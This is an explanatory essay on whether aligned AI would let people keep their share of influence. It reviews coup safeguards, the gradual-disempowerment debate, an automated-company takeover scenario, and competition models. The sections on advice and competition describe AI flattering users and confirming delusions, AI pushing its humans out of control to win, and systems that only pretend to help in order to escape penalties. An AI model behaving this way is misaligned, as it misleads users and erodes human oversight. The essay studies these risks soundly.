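| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
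| Price paid when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so an agent's model changed the price by roughly 12% or 13%. Some individual differences were much larger. The same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The volunteers with weaker agents did not clearly notice their disadvantage. Anthropic showed the results of all four markets to the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to establish that users never notice a weak agent, but it suggests that they may not notice soon enough to replace it.

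Telling an agent to bargain harder did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for those prices, the instructions had no statistically significant effect. However, the company noted that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that the way people prompt their agents does affect the results, so it is too early to conclude that instructions don't matter.

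The results also call for caution because the volunteers were colleagues who chose to take part, they were trading household items, and all the agents came from one company. Professional traders with more at stake might behave very differently. The price estimates cover only completed deals, so they could exaggerate Opus's bargaining skill if it was also better at finding good opportunities.

Still, this is fairly direct evidence that having an AI representative doesn't guarantee equal representation. Both sides can benefit from a trade, but every extra dollar the seller gets comes from the buyer. If a family paid 12% more for everything it bought, it would get about 11% less for its money. Such losses are more likely where people negotiate individually, as they do over houses, salaries and legal settlements. They probably wouldn't occur in a shop that charged everyone the same price.

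### Building refusal into AI

Developers could replace the protection that human refusal now provides by training AI to obey the law and to refuse requests to plant hidden loyalties or help with a coup. Armies could divide their robots among many officers, so that a general who wanted to use a large force would still have to persuade other people. They could also require several officials to approve major orders.

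Forethought acknowledges that the rules would be difficult to write. Laws are often ambiguous, so somebody has to decide how the AI should interpret them. If every system followed the rulings of one committee, that committee could stage a coup. Today, soldiers would probably ignore a court that claimed the powers of the president and the legislature. An AI that always deferred to the court would remove that protection.

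A powerful leader could also try to remove the restrictions. Forethought thinks the restrictions would still help, because some leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. Other powerful people would have reason to defend the restrictions, since none of them could be sure who would benefit from a coup. That seems plausible while several groups have enough power to object, but it is less reassuring in an emergency, when officials may accept weaker safeguards to act faster.

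### Who should get access

Wider access would help people watch the powerful and defend themselves. Legislators could use good AI to examine a government's plans, and journalists could use it to look for corruption. Forethought recommends giving the public access to systems that are good at political strategy wherever possible. Where it isn't possible, Forethought recommends giving people from different parties and organisations the same access as the head of state and the company's executives.

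The same approach would be reckless for a system that could design weapons of mass destruction. A majority might reasonably prefer less equal access to such a system, because one malicious user could do enormous harm. Forethought recommends keeping it from the public and having several government bodies oversee it. Restricting access to a few people increases the danger of a coup only if nobody else can see or limit how they use the system.

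Hacking is a harder case because defenders must find a weakness before they can repair it. Forethought suggests giving new hacking abilities first to the people who protect important systems, while several groups monitor how those people use them. Once the defenders have repaired the weaknesses they find, the developer can give more people access. Until then, the defenders would have an advantage that others could not copy, but giving everyone access immediately would let attackers find the same weaknesses before anyone had repaired them.

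A similar conflict arises over whether a government should combine its country's AI companies into one project. A single project might be easier to protect from foreign spies, and it would have no domestic competitors pressing it to cut corners on safety. But it would leave the country without an independent developer whose AI could check the project's work. Forethought would avoid such a merger unless it was necessary to reduce other dangers, and would want the courts, the legislature and preferably allied countries to oversee any merged project.

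## Whether AI advisers would solve governance problems

Safeguards against a coup only help if officials and voters see the danger in time and agree on a response. Governments often fail at this even when nobody is plotting against them. They put off dealing with slow-moving problems, keep rules that few people would defend, and get stuck in contests that every side would like to stop. Some researchers expect aligned AI to help with these failures too, because people could ask it what an arrangement would lead to and change it if they disliked the answer.

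*Gradual Disempowerment* claims that humans could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its designers wanted. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was sceptical of this in a 2025 online discussion of the paper. He expected people to ask their AI what would happen under various ways of running a company or a country. If it predicted that one of them would leave all humans powerless, they would choose another. He found it hard to believe that nobody would ask in a world that had solved alignment.

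He also expected AI representatives to act for people, and his argument is close to a full statement of the share-preservation claim. He thought AI would make excellent representation very cheap, so people could expect to keep about their initial share of influence, at least if they saved rather than spent. An AI that ran a company would answer to its shareholders, who don't want to end up dead or powerless and could vote to change how the company worked. Greenblatt thought democratic governments had similar properties. If a few organisations went astray, everyone else could take them to court.

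One of the paper's authors replied that this was an obvious objection that they had not directly addressed.

### An older argument about automated companies

Greenblatt pointed to comments that Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, wrote in 2021 in response to Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch's post describes several scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or system being responsible.

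In the main story, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another and use robots to build whatever they need. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. Their own board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely keeping it content. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down, and the companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

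Critch argued that the order of events hardly matters. Engineers could lose their jobs before managers, or banks could automate themselves instead of being bypassed, and competition would still push the world in the same direction. He compared this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and the one who left usually catches up. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to stay behind. He therefore doubted that aligning each AI system separately would be enough.

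Kosoy replied that the systems in these stories were misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they did not serve their own users' goals. She accepted that several aligned systems might still interact in ways that produce a result none of their users wanted. But people who had solved single-single alignment, she argued, could ask their AI to design better ways to cooperate. An uncooperative AI would also have reason to make itself cooperative if it saw even a small chance that its rivals would do the same. Kosoy thought this plausible and wanted more research on it.

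Christiano asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine in the company had that goal. He argued that an aligned chief executive, human or machine, would meet with the board and explain where things were heading. Critch answered that the board would already have told the AI to stop holding such meetings because they slowed the company down. The AI might warn that it would serve the board less well without the meetings, and the board would tell it to go ahead anyway. Critch thought every board would wish the others would keep holding meetings, but that the boards would fail to reach an agreement.

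Christiano considered it a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its owners happy while drifting further and further from what they really want. That seems right if the AI knows that its work will lead to its owners' deaths and carries on. But Critch's AI does warn the board, which ignores the warning because its competitors are ignoring theirs. In that version the company goes wrong despite good advice, so the result depends on whether AI could also help the boards reach an agreement.

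### If AI made bargaining cheap

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could settle many conflicts by private agreement if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a factory earns $50,000 a year from a night shift that keeps 10,000 residents awake, and each resident would pay $10 a year for quiet. Quiet is worth $100,000 to them in total, so a deal could leave both sides better off. But nobody would spend an evening negotiating over $10, and each resident would rather let the neighbours pay.

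Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has argued that AI agents could make this kind of bargain practical on a large scale. An agent with information on how much its user valued quiet could find the other residents, agree on everyone's contribution and negotiate with the factory, all for a few cents.

Deals like this could make a society much better at solving its problems, but they would not preserve each group's share of influence. The night shift ends whichever side the law favours, but the residents have to pay the factory at least $50,000 if the law allows the noise, and nothing if it gives them a right to quiet. The result also depends on what people can afford. If the residents had to pay but had lost their wages and could offer only $3 each, they would raise $30,000 and the night shift would continue, however skilfully their AI negotiated.

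Agreements about government are also harder to enforce than contracts with a factory, because a government that breaks its promise may control the courts and the police.

There is some evidence that AI can help people find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained an AI to read the opinions of a small group, write a statement that the group might agree on, and revise it after hearing criticism. Across studies with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together afterwards. The results held up in an online citizens' assembly representative of the UK population. However, nobody in these groups lost money or office because of the statement, and agreeing to give something up is much harder than agreeing on a paragraph.

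AI advice can fix a failure of government only if somebody has an adviser that is honest and good enough to see the problem, asks it, understands what it says, follows the advice, and has enough power for this to make a difference. If each of these five steps had an independent 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because the real steps are not independent and people can try again after a failure. Most of the objections to Greenblatt's argument concern one or another of these steps, and some are much stronger than others.

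### Getting an honest adviser

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, questioned whether anyone was building the kind of adviser Greenblatt had in mind. His impression was that current AI systems are not aligned with individual users, and that nobody was seriously trying to make them so. Companies train their models to be useful to customers within rules the companies choose, rather than to serve one person's interests as faithfully as possible.

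An adviser may also be honest but not capable enough. Another commenter, setting out what they took to be the authors' view, suggested that companies would build whatever sells, and the resulting AI might be superhuman at many tasks but lack the abilities needed to solve an unfamiliar problem in how a society works. There is less practice material for such problems than for coding, and it can take decades to find out whether an answer was right. On the other hand, if even a highly capable AI could not notice that humans were losing power, people would be unlikely to notice it either.

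A similar disagreement arose under Critch's post. One commenter imagined governments handing military decisions to AI systems that meant well but were poor at bargaining. The systems would commit to automatic retaliation, sincerely assure leaders that this was the best policy, and end up in a war too fast for anyone to stop. Carl Shulman, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thought that an AI trusted to control weapons would at least be able to forecast and report the danger. The commenter answered that leaders might trust the AI with military decisions only because they had seen it do well in other areas. Shulman's reply is persuasive for very capable systems, but less reassuring about the years before they exist, when governments will already be making decisions that are hard to reverse.

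The best evidence about honesty comes from how people use AI advice now. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or act against their own values. A small AI model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated this risk in the rest, from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

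| What the AI rater found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe risk of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, about society and culture | about 5% |
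| The same, about healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| The same, about software development | under 1% |

The overall rates are low partly because about 40% of the conversations concerned software. The risk was higher in conversations about people's own lives or about society, which would include advice on governance. In the serious cases, the AI misled people more often by agreeing too readily with what they already believed than by inventing facts, which it rarely did. In some conversations it confirmed that relatives or intelligence agencies were secretly persecuting the user, and treated ordinary events as proof.

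Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. These conversations made up a growing share of those users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the AI, the users, or users' choice of which conversations to rate had changed. If companies train their models on such ratings, the training may favor flattering advisers over honest ones. The researchers also tested an AI model of the kind that companies use to score answers during training. It sometimes scored the riskier answer higher, even though its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers.

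These figures have important limits. The researchers saw one conversation at a time, so they would have missed most people who later regretted taking the advice and didn't return to say so. A high risk rating also doesn't mean that anyone was harmed. All the conversations were with one company's AI, and two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper that raised the concerns they were partly testing.

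Research on flattery supports the same conclusion. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed people's behaviour about 50% more often than humans did. It also reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering AI as better and trusted it more.

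Neither study shows that honest advisers are impossible. Greenblatt's argument assumes that developers have fixed faults in the AI such as flattery. But flattery has been hard to remove partly because users like it, and better alignment research would not change that preference.

### Who would ask

Greenblatt wrote that "we" would ask AI about different ways of governing, and Kulveit asked who "we" meant. He argued that even the most powerful people do not simply decide what they want and do it. A prime minister or chief executive spends much of their time serving the institution, such as by keeping the party in office or making the company grow, and receives money and status in return. They also pursue some aims of their own, respond to pressure from all sides, and try not to harm voters or shareholders too blatantly. Kulveit thought leaders did most of this without noticing, so they sincerely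 believed that whatever suited the institution was best.

If he is right, leaders would ask the AI how to win the next election or raise next year's profits and get excellent answers, but it might never occur to anyone to ask whether an institution is slowly displacing its own members.

Greenblatt agreed that people would be in trouble if they aligned every AI with something like a charity's mission instead of with human beings. But he thought the people in charge would be too shrewd to hand an organisation to an AI that served the organisation's mission rather than them. Board members and ministers care a lot about whether a change will remove them from their positions. He could imagine large parts of the public being misled, but not very powerful people failing to ask for advice before the organisations they ran had misled them too.

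This reply seems strong for leaders, who do pay attention to threats to their own power and would value an adviser that could foresee them. But it applies to rather few people, and Greenblatt himself thought it plausible, even likely, that some of these leaders would use AI to gain power at others' expense, for instance by controlling which advisers everyone else could use.

Limited evidence suggests that powerful people rarely ask such questions now. One of Kulveit's co-authors spent two years asking people at the leading AI companies, including founders, what a good future with advanced AI would look like, and found that almost nobody had thought about it in any detail. Greenblatt agreed that people at these companies generally hadn't thought carefully about the subject. They may ask more once they have an adviser that can answer, but so far they have lacked interest as well as good advice.

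Understanding the answer would also be difficult. One author remarked that he had little idea what the companies he held shares in were doing, and that many chief executives did not understand most of what happened in their own companies. A sceptical commenter replied that shares were still a good investment, because companies mostly serve their owners even when the owners don't follow the details. That is true of profits, which owners can check by looking at their bank balance. It is harder for people to check whether a government still responds to people like them, and anyone who relied on an AI to tell them would have to take its word.

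David Krueger, another co-author, thought organisations would not have time for any of this. Once AI could hold the equivalent of a long meeting in seconds, he argued, a company that waited days for its managers to think would not survive. Greenblatt answered that people could let AI make the everyday decisions and still ask it, now and then, whether they were losing control. Asking occasionally takes little time, though acting on the answer could take much longer.

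### Advice that people don't want

Steven Byrnes, who had criticised the strategy-stealing assumption, was torn about Greenblatt's argument. He found it convincing that people would not knowingly let an AI lead them into disaster. But he also suspected that something like a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom" holds, so that if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences will not create it.

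Byrnes gave several examples. Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have consulted any economist in the world about price controls, and Byrnes thought all the best ones would have advised against them. Chávez either did not ask or did not listen, and it is not obvious why he would have treated an AI differently. Religious fundamentalists would avoid an AI known for talking people out of their faith. Someone who badly wants to believe something might watch two AIs debate it and come away with better excuses for believing it. If an AI stated a truth that was currently taboo, its developers might apologise and retrain it.

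Byrnes also discussed the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when, as he described it, American officials made it illegal to test people for the disease. An AI would have told any official who asked that banning testing was a terrible idea, but he thought nobody would have asked. Junior officials would have asked what the standard procedure was, and senior ones which decision was least likely to embarrass them. An aligned AI could have answered these questions correctly, and the ban would still have gone ahead.

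The best argument against relying on AI advice to fix governments is that each official has a reason to ask a narrow question. The argument is strong because it applies even when the AI is honest and the officials are intelligent. A good adviser might raise the wider problem without being asked, as good civil servants sometimes do, but the official could find this annoying and choose a different adviser.

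Christiano held that if people end up dead or miserable despite having AI that could have helped, the AI can't have been aligned. Byrnes disagreed, because people want conflicting things. Someone may want both to live a long life and to avoid questioning a cherished belief that will eventually kill them. An AI would be doing part of what that person wants whether it respected the belief or challenged it.

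He then argued against himself. An AI could give more weight to the preferences people would endorse after careful thought, and they would surely rank staying alive above protecting a belief. This is close to Christiano's idea of serving a user's preferences on reflection. Byrnes replied that the wisdom would then come from the developers, who had decided which preferences should count for more. People who were not yet wise would still choose which AI to use, and they might reject this one. Like Dai, Byrnes thought people's considered preferences would be hard to work out. An AI that deliberately made its users wiser would also be changing them, so they might not be able to correct it if the developers had made a mistake.

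Byrnes had answers to these points too. Researchers might find a practical way to identify considered preferences, perhaps by having AI systems debate each other. He thought it was an exaggeration to say that such users would have lost control. The makers of the most powerful AI might also turn out to be unusually wise and use it themselves to work out a good future, without waiting for everyone else to adopt it. He was not sure he believed any of this. His last answer also solves the problem of unwise users by letting a small group decide for most people.

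Kulveit had written about a related difficulty, which he calls self-unalignment. A person's values often conflict with one another, so there may be no single thing that they want an AI to be aligned with. Kulveit thought that if an AI repeatedly helped such a person refine their values, they could end up with almost any values, including terrible ones. He mentioned a book reviewer who worried that a clever philosopher could argue him step by step from his own values to the conclusion that seagulls should peck out his eyes, and who would rather not engage with such arguments. An AI would be much better at making these arguments than any philosopher.

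Kulveit thought this made the idea of an adviser that is both wise and aligned with one person incoherent. That goes too far, because people's wishes often conflict and a good doctor or lawyer can still help them without settling the conflict. Another commenter suggested that users could tell an AI not to follow their values to conclusions in which they suffer or die. Kulveit said that current AI systems already seem to do a lot of this interpretation, sometimes with surprisingly sane results. The problem is more serious for decisions that can't be undone, because two equally faithful advisers could lead the same person to very different choices depending on which wish they emphasised.

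### Having the power to act

Even an adviser that warns someone they are losing influence might not help them keep it. Kulveit imagined a conversation in which the AI tells its user that only a massive reform of the government would help. The AI then politely offers mental health tips instead of advice on anything that might destabilise the government, explaining that such advice would be illegal and that the government's own AI systems are watching.

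The objection is unconvincing in a working democracy, where campaigning for reform is legal and a law-abiding AI could help its user write to legislators, find allies or run for office. It is much stronger where the law protects the people in power. Forethought's main safeguard against coups is AI that refuses to break the law. If a coup succeeded anyway and the new rulers rewrote the law, the same refusal would protect them from everyone else. There may be no simple rule that lets an AI help the opponents of a dictatorship but not the opponents of a democracy, since both groups will claim to be opposing a dictatorship.

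Most people also can't change a government's course alone. Shulman's version of the hope avoids this problem because it concerns advisers to people who already have power. He pointed out that the United States, its allies and China produce much of the world's output, and have invaded small countries and regulated companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction. If honest AI advisers told them that competition between automated companies was about to kill everyone, including them, a handful of governments could agree to stop it. He accepted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but thought it unlikely.

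His argument is a good reason to expect that leaders with aligned AI would avoid a disaster that threatened them personally, but it gives no comparable reason to expect them to prevent one that threatened only other people. For example, if an adviser reported that a new arrangement would leave 90% of citizens without any influence, a head of state might see this as an advantage.

One of Kulveit's co-authors described how things might go wrong even with a well-meaning government. The government deploys an AI slightly more capable than humans, and its factions argue over whether the AI should care about world peace or put the country first. The AI's instructions become a muddled mixture that the factions keep trying to edit, and the government never manages to arrange cooperation with other countries. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, and everybody else permanently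 loses their influence. Better advice would not have settled the argument, because the factions wanted different things. Greenblatt agreed that aligning an AI with such a target could be disastrous.

### If only a few people listen

Another commenter suggested that it might not matter very much if most people ignored good advice, because the loss would happen only once, like the loss from spending instead of saving in Christiano's argument. Only people who ignored AI advice would lose their influence.

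Suppose that influence is spread evenly, that 1% of people follow their AI's advice, and that everyone else eventually loses all their influence. If the lost influence goes to AI systems that nobody controls, humans keep 1% of the total, which would still be an enormous amount of the universe's resources. The commenter noted that people differ in how much losing the other 99% would upset them. The people who follow the advice might also teach others to use their advisers better, so the final figure could be higher.

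The lost influence could instead go to the people who listened, in which case humans would keep all of it, but only 1% of them would hold any. In both cases, the other 99% end up with nothing. So the argument is a reasonable answer to the fear that humanity will lose all its influence, but the share-preservation claim still fails. In his own conclusion, Greenblatt similarly expected that "some" humans would hold most of the power if the technical problems of alignment were solved, and he did not think that a typical person should find this reassuring.

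The loss might also happen more than once. People and their heirs would have to keep listening to their advisers for as long as their situation kept changing. If they lost 1% of their remaining influence each year because somebody ignored a warning, they would have half of it left after 69 years, just as Millidge's owners kept half after 69 rounds of growth. To avoid this, they would need to reach an arrangement that a later mistake could not undo.

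Byrnes's more immediate objection was that some problems can't be solved by only the people who listen to their AI advisers. If half of the relevant governments let their AIs negotiate a treaty to stop a dangerous race and the other half reject the idea, the race continues. Half of the officials in a health ministry could ask how to keep testing legal, and the ban might still take effect. A few unwise shareholders could outvote all the others if they hold a majority of a company's votes. In these cases, good advice protects nobody unless nearly everyone with a say follows it. Competition could make this worse if those who ignore the advice gain power by doing so, as one side does in Krueger's model of two teams that must decide whether to keep humans in charge.

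## Whether competition erodes human control of aligned AI

People could follow the advice of honest AI advisers and still lose influence if staying in charge slowed them down, because a rival that let AI make every decision would never have to wait for a human. David Krueger expressed this worry as a small model in his 2025 exchange with Ryan Greenblatt.

Krueger considered a contest between two teams, A and B, each made up of some humans and their AI. The humans begin in charge of both teams and must decide whether to stay in charge for the next week. Team A's humans tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B's humans ask for the same thing, provided they are sure to stay in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicted that team A would survive but its humans would no longer be in power.

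If the teams start with equal resources and equally good AI, team A can't do worse than team B, because A can use any plan that B can. A does better if the most effective plan involves pushing the humans aside. The result therefore depends on how much more effective that plan is, and on what happens to the team that comes second.

### Greenblatt's replies

Greenblatt found the model reasonable in outline, but he asked why only one team could survive. If both do, the outcome depends on how much power B loses relative to A and whether the losses continue. Suppose B loses 10% of its power in the first week by keeping humans in charge, and nothing afterwards. B then has 47% of the two teams' combined power, and it keeps that share if both teams grow at the same rate. If B instead loses 10% relative to A every week, after a year it has about 0.4% as much power as A. Greenblatt expected a single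 loss, and thought Krueger had in mind a continuing alignment tax.

He also doubted that B's humans would have to slow their AI down, since they could let it make the decisions and pursue power as quickly as A's AI. The humans would still decide how to use the resources in the long run. The only extra cost would be keeping them alive, which Greenblatt thought would be tiny. He put the cost of feeding everyone today at about 1% of the world's output.

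Another participant objected that food is a low standard, and that supporting everyone at today's level of comfort would take roughly all of today's output. This burden would shrink as the economy grew, but until then a country that looked after its whole population might fall behind one that spent everything on power. Greenblatt was defending the claim that some humans could stay in control, and he thought they could support everyone else cheaply. The share-preservation claim is harder to defend, because a group with many people and little capital would have to spend far more of its income on living costs than a few rich owners.

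Krueger had argued that leaders who refused to hand decisions to AI would struggle to keep their positions. Leaders who cared most about their immediate political survival would do better, and might feel powerful even as AI took over more of their decisions. Greenblatt again appealed to owners' self-interest, adding that they would lose control only by making a huge mistake, which they could avoid without cooperating with their rivals.

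He accepted that this argument wasn't conclusive, because a struggle for power can in principle leave everyone with almost nothing. He also thought competition could do terrible harm without ending human control. For example, he found it plausible that conflict would kill more than half of all people while some of the survivors remained in charge. Any group that died out would lose its share of influence.

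### A gamble that careful owners might take

Krueger also described how owners might knowingly risk losing control. An aligned AI might offer to build a successor that would let them win, while telling them that the successor had only a 90% chance of being aligned, and they might accept.

To see why, suppose two equally strong teams receive this offer. Only one can survive, and a team that accepts always beats one that refuses. The table shows the chance that a team's own humans end up in control.

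| | Rival refuses | Rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Team refuses | 50% | 0% |
| Team accepts | 90% | 45% |

Each team does better by accepting, whatever its rival does. But if both accept, each has a 45% chance of ending up in control instead of 50%, and there is a 10% chance that no humans do. An honest adviser could explain this to both teams, and accepting would still be the best choice for each. If both teams survived and accepted a similar offer with every new generation of AI, each would have less than a 50% chance of still having an aligned system after seven generations.

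The teams could escape by agreeing to refuse, if each could check that the other kept its word. A limit that weakened both teams equally would leave their relative power unchanged. Krueger was pessimistic about such agreements because he saw companies and countries already prioritizing being first to build superhuman AI over building it carefully. He also expected ideologies that welcomed an AI takeover to become more popular, and their followers would have no reason to accept limits. Greenblatt expected some coordination but thought owners could keep control without it if researchers had solved alignment.

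Greenblatt would probably count a bad successor as a failure of alignment. In a similar case he worked through, company A wants power for its AI systems and their descendants, while company B wants its humans to control as many resources as possible. B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. If both know how to align AI, B has almost a 50% chance of winning, even when the winner takes everything.

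If they don't, B might stop for a month to work on safety. It would then win the race only if it had started more than a month ahead, which has a one in three chance. Greenblatt gave the month's work a 50% chance of success, so B's humans would end up in control in one case out of six. He attributed this drop to B's difficulty in aligning its AI and A's indifference to human control. He did not think it showed that people would gradually lose control of AI that was already aligned.

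That distinction is fair, but B's humans have to know that their AI is aligned before they can rely on it. Krueger expected thorough checks to remain very expensive even after researchers had solved alignment, and he thought it would be irresponsible to trust even a perfectly aligned system without them. A rival that skipped the checks and happened to have an aligned AI would avoid that expense. This seems to be Krueger's best reply, because it explains how careful people could keep falling behind even when every competing system was aligned.

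### Rules that AI agents enforce on one another

Economists and other researchers have since built more detailed models of how competition affects AI that helps people. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) imagined AI agents running farms after humans have lost control of the agents. Each farm grows hops or barley, and its agent must trade with a farm that grows the other crop to make beer. The agent sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die in every round, and agents that invested more have a better chance of acquiring the new farms that replace them.

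Each agent follows a "constitution", a short list of principles in ordinary language. A new farm inherits the constitution of the farm that acquired it. Agents can read each other's constitutions before deciding whether to trade.

An agent that gives half its beer to humans can invest only the other half in growth. A selfish agent can trade with it and invest everything, so selfish agents grow twice as fast and eventually replace the generous ones. Generous agents might respond by trading only with others that share. But when everyone shares, an agent that doesn't check its partners does just as well as one that does. Agents that don't check can therefore become common, which gives selfish agents partners to trade with. Chassang proved that adding a fixed number of further requirements, such as trading only with agents that check their own partners, doesn't solve the problem.

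A recursive rule does better. An agent following it trades only with partners that share with humans and follow the rule themselves. If nearly all agents have adopted the rule, an agent that weakens it in any way finds hardly anyone to trade with and dies out.

But the recursive rule fails if enough agents abandon it together. Suppose a fraction u of the agents are selfish and the rest enforce the rule, so each kind trades only with its own. A selfish agent finds a partner with probability u and invests all its beer. An enforcer finds one with probability 1 − u and invests half. The selfish agents grow faster when u is greater than (1 − u)/2, or when they make up more than a third of the population. Chassang also considered agents that occasionally change type at random, with changes equally likely in both directions. With only ten farms and very rare changes, his formula gives the enforcers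 about 0.2% of the population on average in the long run.

He therefore proposed pragmatic enforcers. When these agents are in a large majority, they share with humans and exclude other agents. Otherwise they behave like selfish agents and wait. If the thresholds are suitable and agents very rarely change type, a population of pragmatic and selfish agents consists entirely of pragmatic agents at least half the time.

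Chassang then ran the game with agents that used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. For each starting constitution, he ran ten simulations with 100 farms and 100 rounds. Under three of the constitutions, agents were to give humans at least half their beer. Under the pragmatic one, they were to give at least half if their partner promised to share, and 30% otherwise. The agents revised their constitutions after every round to include what they had learned, and a principle was sometimes replaced with a new one written from recent experience.

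| Starting constitution | Average share of beer sent to humans | Total beer sent to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with humans | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Share, and trade only with those who share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Share, and enforce the recursive rule | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Enforce pragmatically | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Enforcement helped, but sharing declined over time under all four constitutions. In the last 20 rounds, agents that had started with one of the first three sent humans only about 6% of their beer. Few constitutions became purely selfish, but promises to humans became weaker or more conditional, or gave way to notes about which seeds grew best. The recursive enforcers also refused so many trades that humans received hardly more beer than under the simpler trading rule.

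The experiment doesn't show how quickly this would happen in practice, because Chassang made farms die and principles change unusually often to save time and money. His rules also work only if agents can tell which principles their partners really follow. If one company could make beer without trading, nobody could punish it by refusing to trade. Giving away half of everything is also far more than the small sacrifice Greenblatt had in mind.

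### When AI no longer needs human help

Competition can also favor helpful AI, if AI sometimes needs people to rescue it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models families of AI systems that earn resources and use them to run more copies. Each copy can spend all its resources on growth or use some to help humans. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure in shared infrastructure, hits every copy in a family. If people prefer to rescue copies that have helped them, a helpful copy has less to spend on growth but is more likely to be rescued after a shock.

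Suppose only people can rescue AI after a shock, and they always recognise helpful copies but give them no reward other than rescue. In the family that grows fastest in the long run, a fraction p/c of copies then help people, where p is the probability of a shock in each round and c is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. If p is 2% and c is 10%, 20% of the copies help.

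This insurance becomes less valuable as AI learns to recover on its own. With the same figures, no helpful behaviour survives in the long run once AI can do about a fifth as much to restore itself as humans can. The insurance also fails if people stop checking which systems deserve help. Checking takes effort and everyone may share the benefit, so each person has a reason to leave it to others.

Lo and Zhao give an example of what could happen after human control ends, if people also stop favoring helpful systems. Suppose helping reduces an AI's growth by 5% in each round and shocks are rare. After 50 rounds, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems has fallen to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its original value. If each round of training and deployment takes six months, this happens in 25 years.

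This 8% is a ratio between two populations, not helpful systems' share of the total. But even a very large majority does not last. If helpful systems begin with 99% of the total, they still have about 88% after 50 rounds but only about 37% after 100.

Where people continue to favour helpful systems, helpful behaviour can decline much more slowly. In three simulations of this kind, its average share was still at least 87% after 50 rounds. It typically took 600 to 2,200 rounds to come close to its long-run level, which ranged from 20% to 48%.

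People could also restrict systems that seem selfish, but very harsh restrictions can favor systems that only pretend to help. In one example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and the people checking make mistakes 10% of the time. Honestly helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty for seeming selfish is between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. Selfish systems grow faster if the penalty is smaller, and if it is larger, mistaken penalties slow helpful systems so much that pretending works better.

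Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, since nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved. They also leave out the organisations that develop AI and decide which systems to deploy. This matters for the share-preservation claim because those organisations would be among the owners of the competing AI.

### How many systems must be aligned, and how well

People may be unable to rescue AI or trade with it, but they could still do well if it cared about them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asked how much AI would have to care. He treated humans and AI as two sides bargaining over resources. If bargaining failed, people might be worse off than before AI existed, for instance because AI outbid them for land and energy. They might therefore accept a deal that left them poorer than before AI, because having no deal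 would be worse.

People can insist on more from AI if it needs something they supply or if they can seriously harm it. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. Once both are gone, people remain as well off as before only if the AI values their welfare enough to give up resources for them.

Suppose the AI puts a weight α on human welfare and 1 − α on its own goal. People need a tenth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and their welfare at that level is 0.63 in Mohseni's units. If the AI could produce κ units of its goal with all the resources, leaving people their tenth would reduce that by κ/10. The AI gains from doing so only if 0.63α is greater than (1 − α)κ/10. This requires α to be at least 14% when κ is 1, 61% when κ is 10, and 94% when κ is 100.

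The exact percentages depend on how we measure human welfare and the AI's goal. They approach 100% only if the AI always wants more resources and its ability to use them grows faster than people's needs shrink. If technology let people live well on fewer and fewer resources, an AI that cared only moderately about them might leave them enough.

One well-aligned system would not protect people from the rest. Several systems might all care about people to some extent, but each could leave supporting them to the others. Mohseni found that if systems that keep more resources also grow faster, a single insufficiently aligned one could push people's standard of living down to its pre-AI level or lower. Every system with substantial resources would have to be sufficiently aligned and stay that way.

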